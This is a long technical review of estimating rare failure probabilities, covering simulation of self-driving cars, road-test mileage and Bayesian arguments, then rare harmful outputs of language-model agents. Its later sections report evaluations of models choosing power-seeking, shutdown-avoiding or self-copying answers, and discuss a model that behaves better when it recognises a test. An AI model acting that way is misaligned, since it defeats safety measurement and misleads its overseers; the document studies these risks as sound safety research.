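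*TeraSim* (2025) earlier reported 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware Universe, "about 2,000 times" the human rate. More than half of the change in this ratio comes from the human figure, which was then 1.86 crashes per million miles. An earlier version of the assessment, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), describes about 3,500 test runs over 936 hours of computing. Importance sampling is hardly necessary for software this unsafe, because about 33,000 miles of plain simulation would produce 100 crashes. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the method would be for a car as safe as a human driver.

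### How an accelerated estimate can be confidently wrong

Suppose a car drives through crosswinds whose strength X follows a standard normal distribution, positive for gusts from the left and negative for gusts from the right. The car crashes if X is at least 4 or at most −4. Each event has a probability of about 3.17 in 100,000, so the crash probability is about 6.33 in 100,000.

The tester's search finds the crashes in gusts from the left, so the tester chooses a normal distribution centred on 4 for Q. About half of the runs now crash, and each of these has the weight e^(8 − 4x). After 10,000 runs, the estimate is about 3.17 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of 2%. This is half the true value, but the standard error does not reflect the shortfall.

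The estimate is still unbiased because the tester's distribution can produce a gust of −4 or less, with a probability of about 6 in 10 quadrillion. Such a run would have a weight in the tens of billions, which would make up for all the campaigns that missed it. No realistic campaign will contain one, so neither the estimate nor the observed variance will reflect the missing half.

Arief and colleagues prove a more general result, in which the two failure regions can be at different distances from the centre. As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the observed relative error most likely remains small. The missed region can also contain most of the failure probability. If gusts from the right cause a crash from −3 instead of −4, the same tester still reports 3.17 in 100,000, which is about 44 times too low.

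### Remedies that come with a proof

One remedy is to sample around every dominating point, which is roughly the most likely failing condition in its part of the failure region. In the crosswind example, these points are 4 and −4. If the tester draws half of the runs around each, the estimate is correct and its relative standard error is 2%, the same as for the wrong estimate. Arief and colleagues prove that this approach stays efficient as failures become rarer. The proof requires a known input distribution without heavy tails, a failure region of a suitable shape and a complete list of the dominating points, which nobody has for a car that they can only test as a black box.

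Their own method, Deep-PrAE, instead gives an upper bound by deliberately overestimating the set of conditions that cause a crash. It assumes that if a condition causes a crash, any condition that is at least as extreme in every respect does too. For example, if the car is safe when another car cuts in 10 metres per second slower and the road is moderately wet, it must also be safe with a smaller speed difference on a drier road. Each safe run therefore shows that all milder conditions are safe. A neural network learns to separate safe conditions from dangerous ones, and the program sets the network's threshold so that it labels a condition safe only if a safe run was at least as extreme in every respect. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of the conditions not labelled safe. If the network is poor, the bound is too high but still valid, apart from sampling error.

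Real driving software may not meet this condition. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call an autopilot rational if passing a difficult test implies that it passes easier ones. They also define determinacy: if an autopilot can complete a manoeuvre from the start, it can also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested lacked these properties. If an autopilot handles a sharp cut-in but fails on a gentle one, Deep-PrAE could treat conditions that cause crashes as safe.

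A tester who can't assume this can add plain runs to check for failures the search missed. The tester first sets the boundaries of the known failure region and estimates its contribution to the crash probability by importance sampling, then draws plain runs from normal traffic and counts only the crashes outside that region. If three million runs contain none, the unknown failures have a total probability below one in a million at 95% confidence. In the crosswind example, 100,000 plain runs have a 96% chance of including a crash in a gust from the right. This method requires only independent runs drawn from the right distribution, but it takes as many plain runs as it would without importance sampling, which saves runs only in measuring the known failures.

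### Between the simulator and the road

Even a perfect estimate gives only the crash probability in the simulator. The earlier TaxiNet tests could detect the effect of shadows because the flight simulator drew them. To estimate a crash rate, *TeraSim* bypassed the sensors and gave Autoware's planning software the true positions of nearby objects and the state of the traffic lights. A car that plans well but fails to detect cyclists would do well in such a test. O'Kelly and colleagues supplied rendered images, so their estimates include some perception errors, but only those that occur with lighting and surfaces the graphics software can reproduce.

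The traffic model P appears in every weight, so a wrong P distorts the estimate, and more runs can't correct it. Rare behaviour affects the result most but has the least data behind it. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects test cases from a very large study of natural driving so that they represent ordinary traffic and also include high-risk cases. But such recordings show how people drive around other people, and O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their traffic data doesn't show how people interact with self-driving cars.

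The best evidence for the Michigan traffic model is that its simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Their mix of crash types also resembles Ann Arbor's. This is an impressive match, although the simulated roads are those of a test track. The match doesn't show how the simulated drivers would respond to a car that stops unexpectedly in a roundabout, as Autoware did. The tests also cover only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather at up to 30 miles per hour.

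Direct comparisons between simulated and real failures are scarce. On the test tracks, the tyres, brakes and steering were real, but the surrounding traffic in the 2023 experiments was virtual. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla on a track in two of the 14 scenarios. It passed both, and they describe their physical tests as a demonstration of feasibility. Testers can repeat simulated crashes on a track to see which ones are artefacts of the simulator, but this doesn't reveal crashes that the simulator never produces. Finding those requires experience on real roads, where any car worth testing rarely crashes.

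### Searching for failures and estimating their probability

Many simulation tools search for crashes without estimating how likely they are. The search can use any method that works, because one realistic crash is enough to show developers a problem. Liu and colleagues used such a search to find that Autoware couldn't get through certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the fault. This kind of search doesn't need an accurate traffic model, as long as the situation it finds can occur in real traffic.

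The share of runs that crash in a search is not a crash probability. In the trained traffic of Feng and colleagues, the car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs, about 20,000 times the rate in natural traffic. They could convert one rate into the other because they knew the weight of every run, but most searches have no weights. Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of the test cases in which someone crossed away from a crosswalk, but the testers had chosen these cases by difficulty, so that figure isn't a crash probability either. A search that finds no crashes doesn't give an upper bound on the probability, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find one.

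Some crashes found by a search don't show a fault in the driving system. Li and colleagues object that many tests create situations the vehicle couldn't handle, such as another car suddenly cutting across its path. To filter these out, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, compare the tested system with a model of a careful and competent driver from a United Nations regulation. They blame the system only if this driver would have avoided the crash. By this standard, the system was to blame for 88.7% of the crashes that their search generated in urban traffic. Two other driver models gave 79.7% and 97.1%, so the share depends considerably on how well a competent driver is assumed to brake. Estimating the total crash rate doesn't require this judgement if the human rate used for comparison also includes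 unavoidable crashes.

Fixing a fault also affects later importance sampling. The search tuned Q to the old software's failures, so if the new version fails under different conditions, the old Q may rarely sample them. The estimated crash probability would then fall after the repair even if the car were no safer.

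## Self-driving cars on public roads: how many miles are enough

On public roads the other drivers are real, so testers don't need a model of traffic or weights to correct for it. They sample the operational profile directly, at least for the streets, weather and hours in which the fleet drives. The difficulty is the number of miles required. Engineers had already faced this problem with aircraft software, where the targets are even stricter.

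### The limits that engineers calculated in 1993

A common requirement for a critical aircraft system is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this is not excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure from that one system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

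In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such a system. If the probability of failure in a 10-hour flight is one in a billion, the mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours. With n copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 10^10/n hours, or 1.14 million years for one copy and 114 years for 10,000. A single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate, and fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

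Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how software reliability improves as developers fix faults. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for it to appear.

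Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Its total running time was 22 times its estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less.

They also calculated what a clean record shows to someone with no prior knowledge of the system. If the failure rate is constant and every rate is equally plausible at the start, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

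t₀ / (t₀ + t).

For t = t₀ this is one half, so an assessor needs a billion hours without failure to have even odds of another billion. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who wants high confidence from a feasible test has to start with very strong beliefs. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before testing.

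### From the human death rate to 275 million miles

Self-driving cars are easier to test than aircraft systems in two respects. A company can run thousands of them, and the human drivers they would replace are much less reliable than an aircraft computer. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. At 30 miles per hour, this is about 3.3 deaths per 10 million hours, over 3,000 times the failure rate in Butler and Finelli's example.

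In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to match this record. With a death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, the zero-failure formula gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death, at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

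If deaths do occur, the fleet needs far more miles. Suppose its observed death rate is 20% below the human one. RAND's figure for this case is about 5 billion miles, which matches the formula

n = λ [ 1.645 / (λ_H − λ) ]²,

where λ is the fleet's death rate and λ_H the human rate. Over that distance, the fleet would have about 43 deaths and human drivers about 54. The difference of 11 is just large enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, that the fleet is as dangerous as human drivers.

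Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before self-driving cars go on sale. However, they assume no prior knowledge about the car and base their calculation only on its mileage and accidents.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

An assessor usually knows more than that, for example from design reviews and simulations. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge, but it requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, and when the data contain few or no deaths, the invented details can determine the answer.

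Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for the parts of the prior that the assessor can defend. It then searches all the priors that fit those parts for the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. Their assessor has to state three numbers:

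- the engineering goal ε, a death rate that the developers tried to achieve;
- the probability θ that they achieved it;
- a floor p_l, which no car can beat because tyres and engines sometimes fail.

In the main example, the assessor wants 95% confidence that the car's death rate is at most p, the human rate. Here ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ (a hundredth of p), θ is 90% and p_l is 10⁻¹⁵.

For a clean record, the least favourable prior places all its probability on two death rates. The 90% goes on ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. The other 10% goes just above p, because a car that barely misses the requirement is the unsafe car most likely to produce a clean record. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is safe enough are approximately

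θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε)).

A confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1. If the prior θ is 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1, so the assessor needs ln(19/9)/(p − ε), or 69 million miles. If θ is 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the distance rises to 476 million miles. The distance matches RAND's 275 million miles when θ is about 50%.

These 69 million miles are a weak test. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of completing them without a death, compared with 5% for 275 million miles. Most of the final confidence comes from the prior, since an assessor who is 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human is already at least 90% sure that it is as safe as one. With a prior of 95%, the formula requires no driving.

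The method also cannot support a claim that the death rate is below ε, however many miles the cars drive without a death, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below that goal. For claims within about a third of ε, the method requires more miles than the zero-failure formula, even with θ at 90%.

### What a death does to the calculation

With k deaths, the odds also include the factor (x₁/x₃)^k, where x₁ and x₃ are the two death rates in the least favourable prior. A death is least likely with the safest possible car, so the 90% in this prior now sits at the floor p_l instead of at ε. One death then divides the odds by p/p_l, which is about 11 million in this example. The second row of the table applies this formula to a record with one death.

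| Deaths so far | Miles needed without a prior | With a 90% prior | With a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 69 million | 476 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.56 billion | 1.96 billion |

The strong prior reduced the distance by three quarters while the record was clean. After one death, it more than triples it.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that after 43 deaths, conservative Bayesian inference needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods. The Bayesian method needs 79 billion miles to support the claim that a fleet's death rate is 20% below the human rate, compared with RAND's 5 billion. However, RAND's figure supports a weaker claim, that a fleet with an observed rate 20% below the human rate is safer than human drivers. An ordinary 95% upper limit needs about 6.4 billion miles to support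 the stronger claim, so the fair ratio is about 12.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the floor of 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessor raises it to 10⁻¹², the 79 billion miles fall to 45 billion. After a death, the result depends heavily on whether the safest possible car is assumed to kill someone once in a trillion miles or once in a quadrillion, a question on which few people have an opinion.

A prior that is least favourable for one claim may be too favourable for another, so an assessor has to search for the least favourable prior separately for each claim. Suppose the assessor has a billion clean miles and wants the expected death rate instead of the confidence that the rate is below a limit. Reusing the two-point prior from the clean-record calculation gives 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. The prior that is least favourable for the expected rate gives 1.48 × 10⁻¹⁰, about a third higher. *Conservative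 Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) makes the same point about the probability that software will handle its next m tasks without failing.

### What could justify a 90% prior

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a safety subsystem without learned components, such as a monitor that stops the car. Engineers can verify such simple software by conventional methods. Clean simulations and the record of similar systems would add to the assessor's confidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, a member of the team argues that this is more realistic than starting from ignorance, because nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions.

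That is a good reason to use a prior, but it doesn't show that 90% is the right figure for a car a hundred times safer than a human driver. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how far a developer's past successes can support such a belief. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected probability of success in the next project is

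(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Eight successes out of eight would give 90%. A success here is an earlier model with fewer than 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, and no developer has eight such models. Confirming that rate for just one would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

A simple monitor also has to recognise danger before it can stop the car. If it relies on the same cameras or learned perception as the driving software, both can miss the same pedestrian. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written programs tend to fail together, because an input that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates the safety argument requires. Simulations can also support the prior, but the simulator's errors carry over into the evidence, even when importance sampling makes the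 statistical error small.

An assessor can at least report how the required mileage changes with the prior. If one expert puts the prior at 90% and another at 50%, the requirement lies between 69 million and about 273 million clean miles, and the experts disagree about evidence from before the road test.

### When the log doesn't record the type of failure

Even a careful prior can give an optimistic result if the data leave out something important. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides many times during a journey whether to allow the car's planned action or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous action (a missed hazard). Some logs record only that the monitor failed, not which type of failure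 occurred.

One study compared assessors who know the type of each failure with assessors who know only the total number of failures. All start with 90% confidence that the failure probability per decision is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and all use conservative Bayesian inference. As long as the log contains no failures, both groups need exactly the same number of decisions.

After one failure, an assessor who knows its type can be far less confident than one who doesn't. Suppose the failure is logged as a false alarm, and the first assessor has assumed only that the total failure probability is above some floor. The least favourable prior can then place its 90% on a monitor that sometimes misses hazards but never gives a false alarm. The false alarm rules out that monitor, so confidence that the real monitor is good enough falls to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. The second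 assessor can't rule out that monitor, because the failure might have been a missed hazard, and so remains more confident.

This extreme result depends on allowing for the possibility that the monitor can't make one of the two errors. Salako and Muhammad also consider an assessor with evidence that each error has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. Confidence can then recover, but slowly. If the failure comes after about 900 billion clean decisions, the assessor with the detailed log needs around 10 trillion more, a thousand times as many as the assessors without the types need.

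Leaving out the failure types can give more confidence than including them, because the calculation without types averages over the possible types, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value that goes into it. The remedy is to calculate the result for every possible division of the failures into false alarms and missed hazards, and to report the lowest. For two failures, there are only three divisions to check.

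Recording the type isn't always easy. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the log doesn't show whether there would have been a crash without the braking. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, including how other people would have moved. Salako and Muhammad assume that engineers do this correctly. Their examples use invented logs instead of fleet data. They also count a missed hazard and an unnecessary stop as equally bad, so the results apply to the monitor's error rate and not directly to crash risk.

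### Miles that resemble each other

These calculations all treat each mile or decision as an independent trial, but a thousand cars in one city run the same software and can drive through the same fog on the same morning.

Salako and Muhammad tested how much independence between decisions matters, using a model in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the last decision was a success, a false alarm or a missed hazard. The assessor wants to show that the failure probability is below 1%, and is not completely sure that the decisions are independent. Confidence in the 1% bound rises with each success at first, but after a very long run of successes it starts to fall and eventually approaches zero.

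Confidence in the system can fall as failure-free miles accumulate, because a system whose failures come in rare clusters can go a very long time without one, even if its average failure rate is too high. Beyond a certain length, such a system is more likely to produce a perfect record than one that meets the target but whose failures are independent of one another. The more the assessor doubts independence, the sooner this happens. Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite earlier results in which even small departures from independence had a large effect.

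### A software update in the middle of the count

Developers keep changing a driverless car's software, so the car rarely stays the same for 275 million miles. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. In principle, the mile count therefore starts again with each version.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence from version A an assessor can keep for version B. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence under the 90% prior. The assessor then states a probability φ that version B is no more dangerous than version A.

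| Probability that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor is 99% sure that version B is no worse than version A, B still needs more than a quarter of the miles in the original test. At 80%, B needs more miles than A did, even though it is probably an improvement, because the assessor was 90% sure that A met the engineering goal but has said only that B is probably no worse than A. If the same design reviews and simulations also cover B, the assessor can start again with a 90% prior and needs only 69 million miles.

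Unless φ is 100%, a longer clean record for version A eventually stops raising confidence in the safety of version B. An extremely good record makes it almost certain that A is safe, but it also makes it more likely that A is excellent and B is worse. The same calculation applies to moving the same software from one city to another, with φ as the probability that the new city is no more dangerous.

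Developers sometimes point to another trend across software versions, a fall in the number of disengagements (times when a human safety driver takes over from the software). Zhao and colleagues consider these figures useful for planning tests but reject them as evidence of safety. As the software improves, safety drivers trust it more and pay less attention, so they may fail to take over when they should. A company can also lower the number by telling drivers to intervene less often.

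### What a fleet's record can resolve

Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The next table shows how many crashes and deaths human drivers would cause over various distances. It uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles that Liu and colleagues took from Michigan's records.

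| Miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Deaths expected at the human rate | Chance of no deaths at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 60 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 100 million | 300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 275 million | 825 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 1 billion | 3,000 | 10.9 | about 1 in 50,000 |

Twenty million miles are more than enough to compare rates for crashes of all kinds. If a fleet had 30 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 60, the 95% confidence interval for its crash rate would be 34% to 71% of the human rate. The same miles provide almost no evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have an 80% chance of causing none over that distance.

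Injuries and airbag deployments fall between these extremes. For any outcome, a fleet that has had no cases must drive far enough for human drivers to have caused about three before we can say with 95% confidence that it is safer. If it has half as many cases as human drivers, it must drive far enough for them to have caused about ten, which for deaths is nearly a billion miles.

Fewer crashes will mean fewer deaths only if the automated driver reduces crashes of every severity by a similar proportion. A car that brakes early could avoid most minor collisions in city traffic and still fail to detect a pedestrian lying in the road. The total number of crashes would then fall while the death rate stayed the same or rose.

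The comparison group can matter as much as the mileage. The national death rate includes motorways, country roads, drunk drivers and old cars, while a taxi fleet may drive only on city streets at moderate speeds. If human drivers on those streets cause half as many deaths per mile as the national average, the required distance without a death doubles to 550 million miles. People often don't report minor crashes, while a driverless car's sensors can record every scrape, so a count of all recorded crashes can make the driverless fleet look worse than it is. Human and driverless figures are comparable only if they cover the same streets and times of day and define a crash in the same way.

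### Stopped school buses

Even a fair comparison of crash rates can miss a situation that the software consistently handles badly. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. Waymo had to recall its driverless cars because of how they behaved around stopped school buses. A recall is the formal procedure for correcting a safety defect, and for software the correction can be an update.

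Crash statistics are slow to reveal such a defect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 20,000 miles and drives past illegally one time in ten, and that one in a thousand of these illegal passes hits a child. In 20 million miles, the fleet meets 1,000 buses and passes 100 of them illegally, but has only about a 10% chance of hitting a child. The defect adds an average of 0.1 crashes over that distance, in which human drivers would have 60. The fleet could halve its overall crash rate and still have this defect.

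Counting what the car does at each school bus reveals the defect much sooner. If the car illegally passes one bus in ten, 30 encounters have a 96% chance of including at least one illegal pass. The fleet would meet that many buses in about 600,000 miles. The analyst has to know that school buses are worth checking and record every encounter, including harmless ones.

After an update, 299 school bus encounters without an illegal pass would show with 95% confidence that the car now fails in less than 1% of such encounters. That would take about 6 million miles of ordinary driving. The developer could collect the encounters faster by sending cars past schools when classes let out. This wouldn't bias the estimated failure rate per encounter as long as the buses, streets and traffic are typical of those the fleet meets in normal service.

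## Language-model agents: forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its input, the prompt, can be any text a user types, so nobody can list the situations that matter as a developer can for a driverless car. The developer can, for example, send the car past stopped school buses and count the illegal passes. In an agent, the model also chooses actions, such as running a program or sending an email, and the results become part of its next input, so the agent and its surroundings form a closed loop, like a car in traffic.

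Testers can still draw prompts at random, run the model and count the bad outputs, but some users look for failures on purpose. Someone who finds a prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 92% chance of getting at least one bad output within 50 tries. Deployed models also process billions of prompts a day, while evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

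### From 10,000 clean tests to a million uses

After 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.0003, or 1 failure in 3,339 uses. A model that fails exactly this often has a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. Over a million uses, a hundred times as many, its chance of never failing is 0.05^100, or about 1 in 10^130, and the expected number of failures is about 300.

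The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show this. If an assessor considered every failure rate equally plausible before testing, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only a 1% chance of a million uses without a failure.

A tester needs about 58 million tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a million uses have at most a 5% chance of producing any failure. The ratio of tests to uses is ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or about 58, regardless of the number of uses.

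### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures from far fewer prompts. A single harmless response doesn't show how likely the prompt was to produce a harmful one, so they estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For one specific harmful sentence, they can compute this from the probabilities the model assigns to the sentence's tokens. For behaviour that can take many forms, they generate at least 100 responses per prompt and count how many show it.

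They then study how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they assume that

−ln Q(n) = C n^(−k),

and they choose the constants C and k to fit the ten highest values in the test.

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as n rises from 100 to 1,000. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, it is 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000, 1.78 for one in 100,000 and 1.19 for one in a million. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst of a million prompts is therefore 10^−1.19, or about 6.5%, although no prompt in the test came close to that.

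To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using Claude models from 2024, they made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the forecasts with results on much larger sets. As a baseline, they also fitted a normal distribution to the transformed probabilities of all the test prompts.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, ten highest values | Average error, normal distribution |
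|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad output (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so the average of 1.7 means a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the result 72% of the time. If this figure and the average of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these errors involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts that used the normal distribution.

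Another experiment tested behaviour closer to that of agents. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no test prompt had raised the probability of the bad answer above 50%, forecasts of the highest probability it would reach were off by an average of 14 percentage points. Jones and colleagues caution that such answers may not match what a model does in open-ended tasks.

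### Why the forecast is not a confidence bound

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, object that these forecasts have no theoretical guarantee. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, allows three families of distributions for the tail. Jones and colleagues assume that the tail belongs to one of them, the Gumbel family, and that the test is large enough for its ten highest values to follow the Gumbel pattern.

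Suppose that one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the failure. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing it. If it does, the ten highest values contain no trace of the fault, and the forecast is the same as for a model without it. From the same 1,000 prompts, we can also conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 prompts in 1,000 exceed the highest elicitation probability observed, whatever the shape of the tail. This bound still holds if the trigger exists, but it is too loose to rule out failures on prompts as rare as one in 50,000.

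The forecast is also sensitive to which prompts are in the test. If the value for one prompt in 100 in the invented example were 10^−5 instead of 10^−6, the forecast for a million prompts would fall from 6.5% to 0.9%. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. These could account for random variation in the ten values but would still depend on the assumed curve. The published checks extend to at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion extrapolates by a factor of a million.

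### Certified bounds for a chosen set of prompts

Other researchers keep the guarantee and limit the claim to prompts they can sample. Nazeri and colleagues consider a single fixed prompt, so responses vary only because of the model's randomness. When 1,000 generated tokens included no harmful responses, their 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probability of a harmful response had upper limits between 3.8% and 28%. The intervals are wide because 1,000 tokens make few responses. For example, an upper limit of 26.4% corresponds to 12 responses.

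They also compute a lower limit that has no sampling error, using a program that searches the tree of possible responses for harmful ones and adds up their exact probabilities. For one prompt about making a bomb, the lower limit on a small Llama model's probability of giving a harmful response was 6 in 10 million, and the upper limit from sampling was 4.9%. The lower limit disproves a claim that the model never fails. A response counted as harmful if it contained one of three listed chemical names, so both limits apply only to the probability of producing those names.

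*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. A program in this language draws independent prompts from the distribution, and the tester computes a Clopper-Pearson interval from the results. With 95% confidence, Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under prompts designed to extract it. The vision-language model Qwen-VL had at most a 10% chance of giving a safe driving response for right turns in rain.

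Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, report lower bounds on the probability of a catastrophic response in a conversation of up to 70% for the worst model. One of their specifications, which Chaudhary and colleagues reproduce, links questions of similar meaning in a network. A conversation follows a path through the network without repeating a question.

A high lower limit is good evidence against a model because it proves that realistic prompts cause failures, but a low upper limit would be much weaker evidence in its favour. Users often repeat a question the model has refused to answer, yet the path distribution assigns zero probability to conversations with repeated questions. If they make up 10% of real conversations, a model could pass every sampled path and still fail in 10% of actual use.

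Attackers also adapt to the model. *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* (Yeon and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that choose software tools from a shared pool, to which an attacker can add misleading ones. For attacks on the search for tools and the choice between them, the guaranteed accuracy fell below 20% after the attacker adapted once. A bound computed before that round would not have applied to the changed pool.

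### Counting runs and attempts by agents

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) applied statistical model checking directly to a simulation with a language-model agent. The simulation was Schelling's segregation model, in which residents move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. One resident used a language model to classify its neighbours, while the others followed the usual rule. The team estimated the share of satisfied residents at each of 60 steps, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.1.

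Twenty runs were enough, and the results matched those of the original model. But with about 320 residents, the one resident that uses the language model can directly change the share by only 0.003, so the test had little chance of detecting its mistakes. The experiment is more informative about running time. The 20 runs took 8,917 seconds with the language model and about two seconds without it. At that speed, the 2,995 failure-free runs needed to rule out a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would take 15 days.

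Testers can start an agent partway through a task to reduce the number of runs they need. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approach for dangerous tasks, where the feared outcome is success. It uses a 2024 evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues divided a task into four milestones and ran two Gemini models ten times from the start of each milestone. Both models failed all 40 runs.

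How much this clean record shows depends on whether a failed attempt erases the agent's progress. If it does, the agent needs four successes in a row; if not, any four are enough. The table gives the results at 97.5% confidence.

| After a failed attempt, the agent | Attempts for which 40 clean runs keep the risk below 1% | Clean runs needed for a risk of at most 0.01% in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
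| starts again from the beginning | 185 | about 1,200 |
| keeps its progress | 10 | about 16 million |

These figures rely on an assumption that the test doesn't check, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. Under this assumption, the agent's chance of success at every milestone, after any history of earlier attempts, is no higher in use than in the test.

A hidden common cause is enough to make the independence assumption false. The 40 failures are compatible with a success probability of 8.8% at each milestone. If the milestones are independent, the chance of passing all four is about 1 in 17,000. But if a single condition, such as a weakness in the server's software, determines whether all four succeed or all four fail, the chance is 8.8%, or about 1 in 11.

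### When a model can recognise the test

The transport assumption also fails if a model behaves differently in tests. Suppose a model never fails on prompts it classifies as tests, and fails on 1 in 1,000 of all others. If it classifies 90% of test prompts and no real prompts as tests, its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 in testing and 1 in 1,000 in real use. A million tests would measure the testing rate precisely but underestimate the real rate by a factor of ten. If the model classifies every test prompt as a test, it will never fail in testing.

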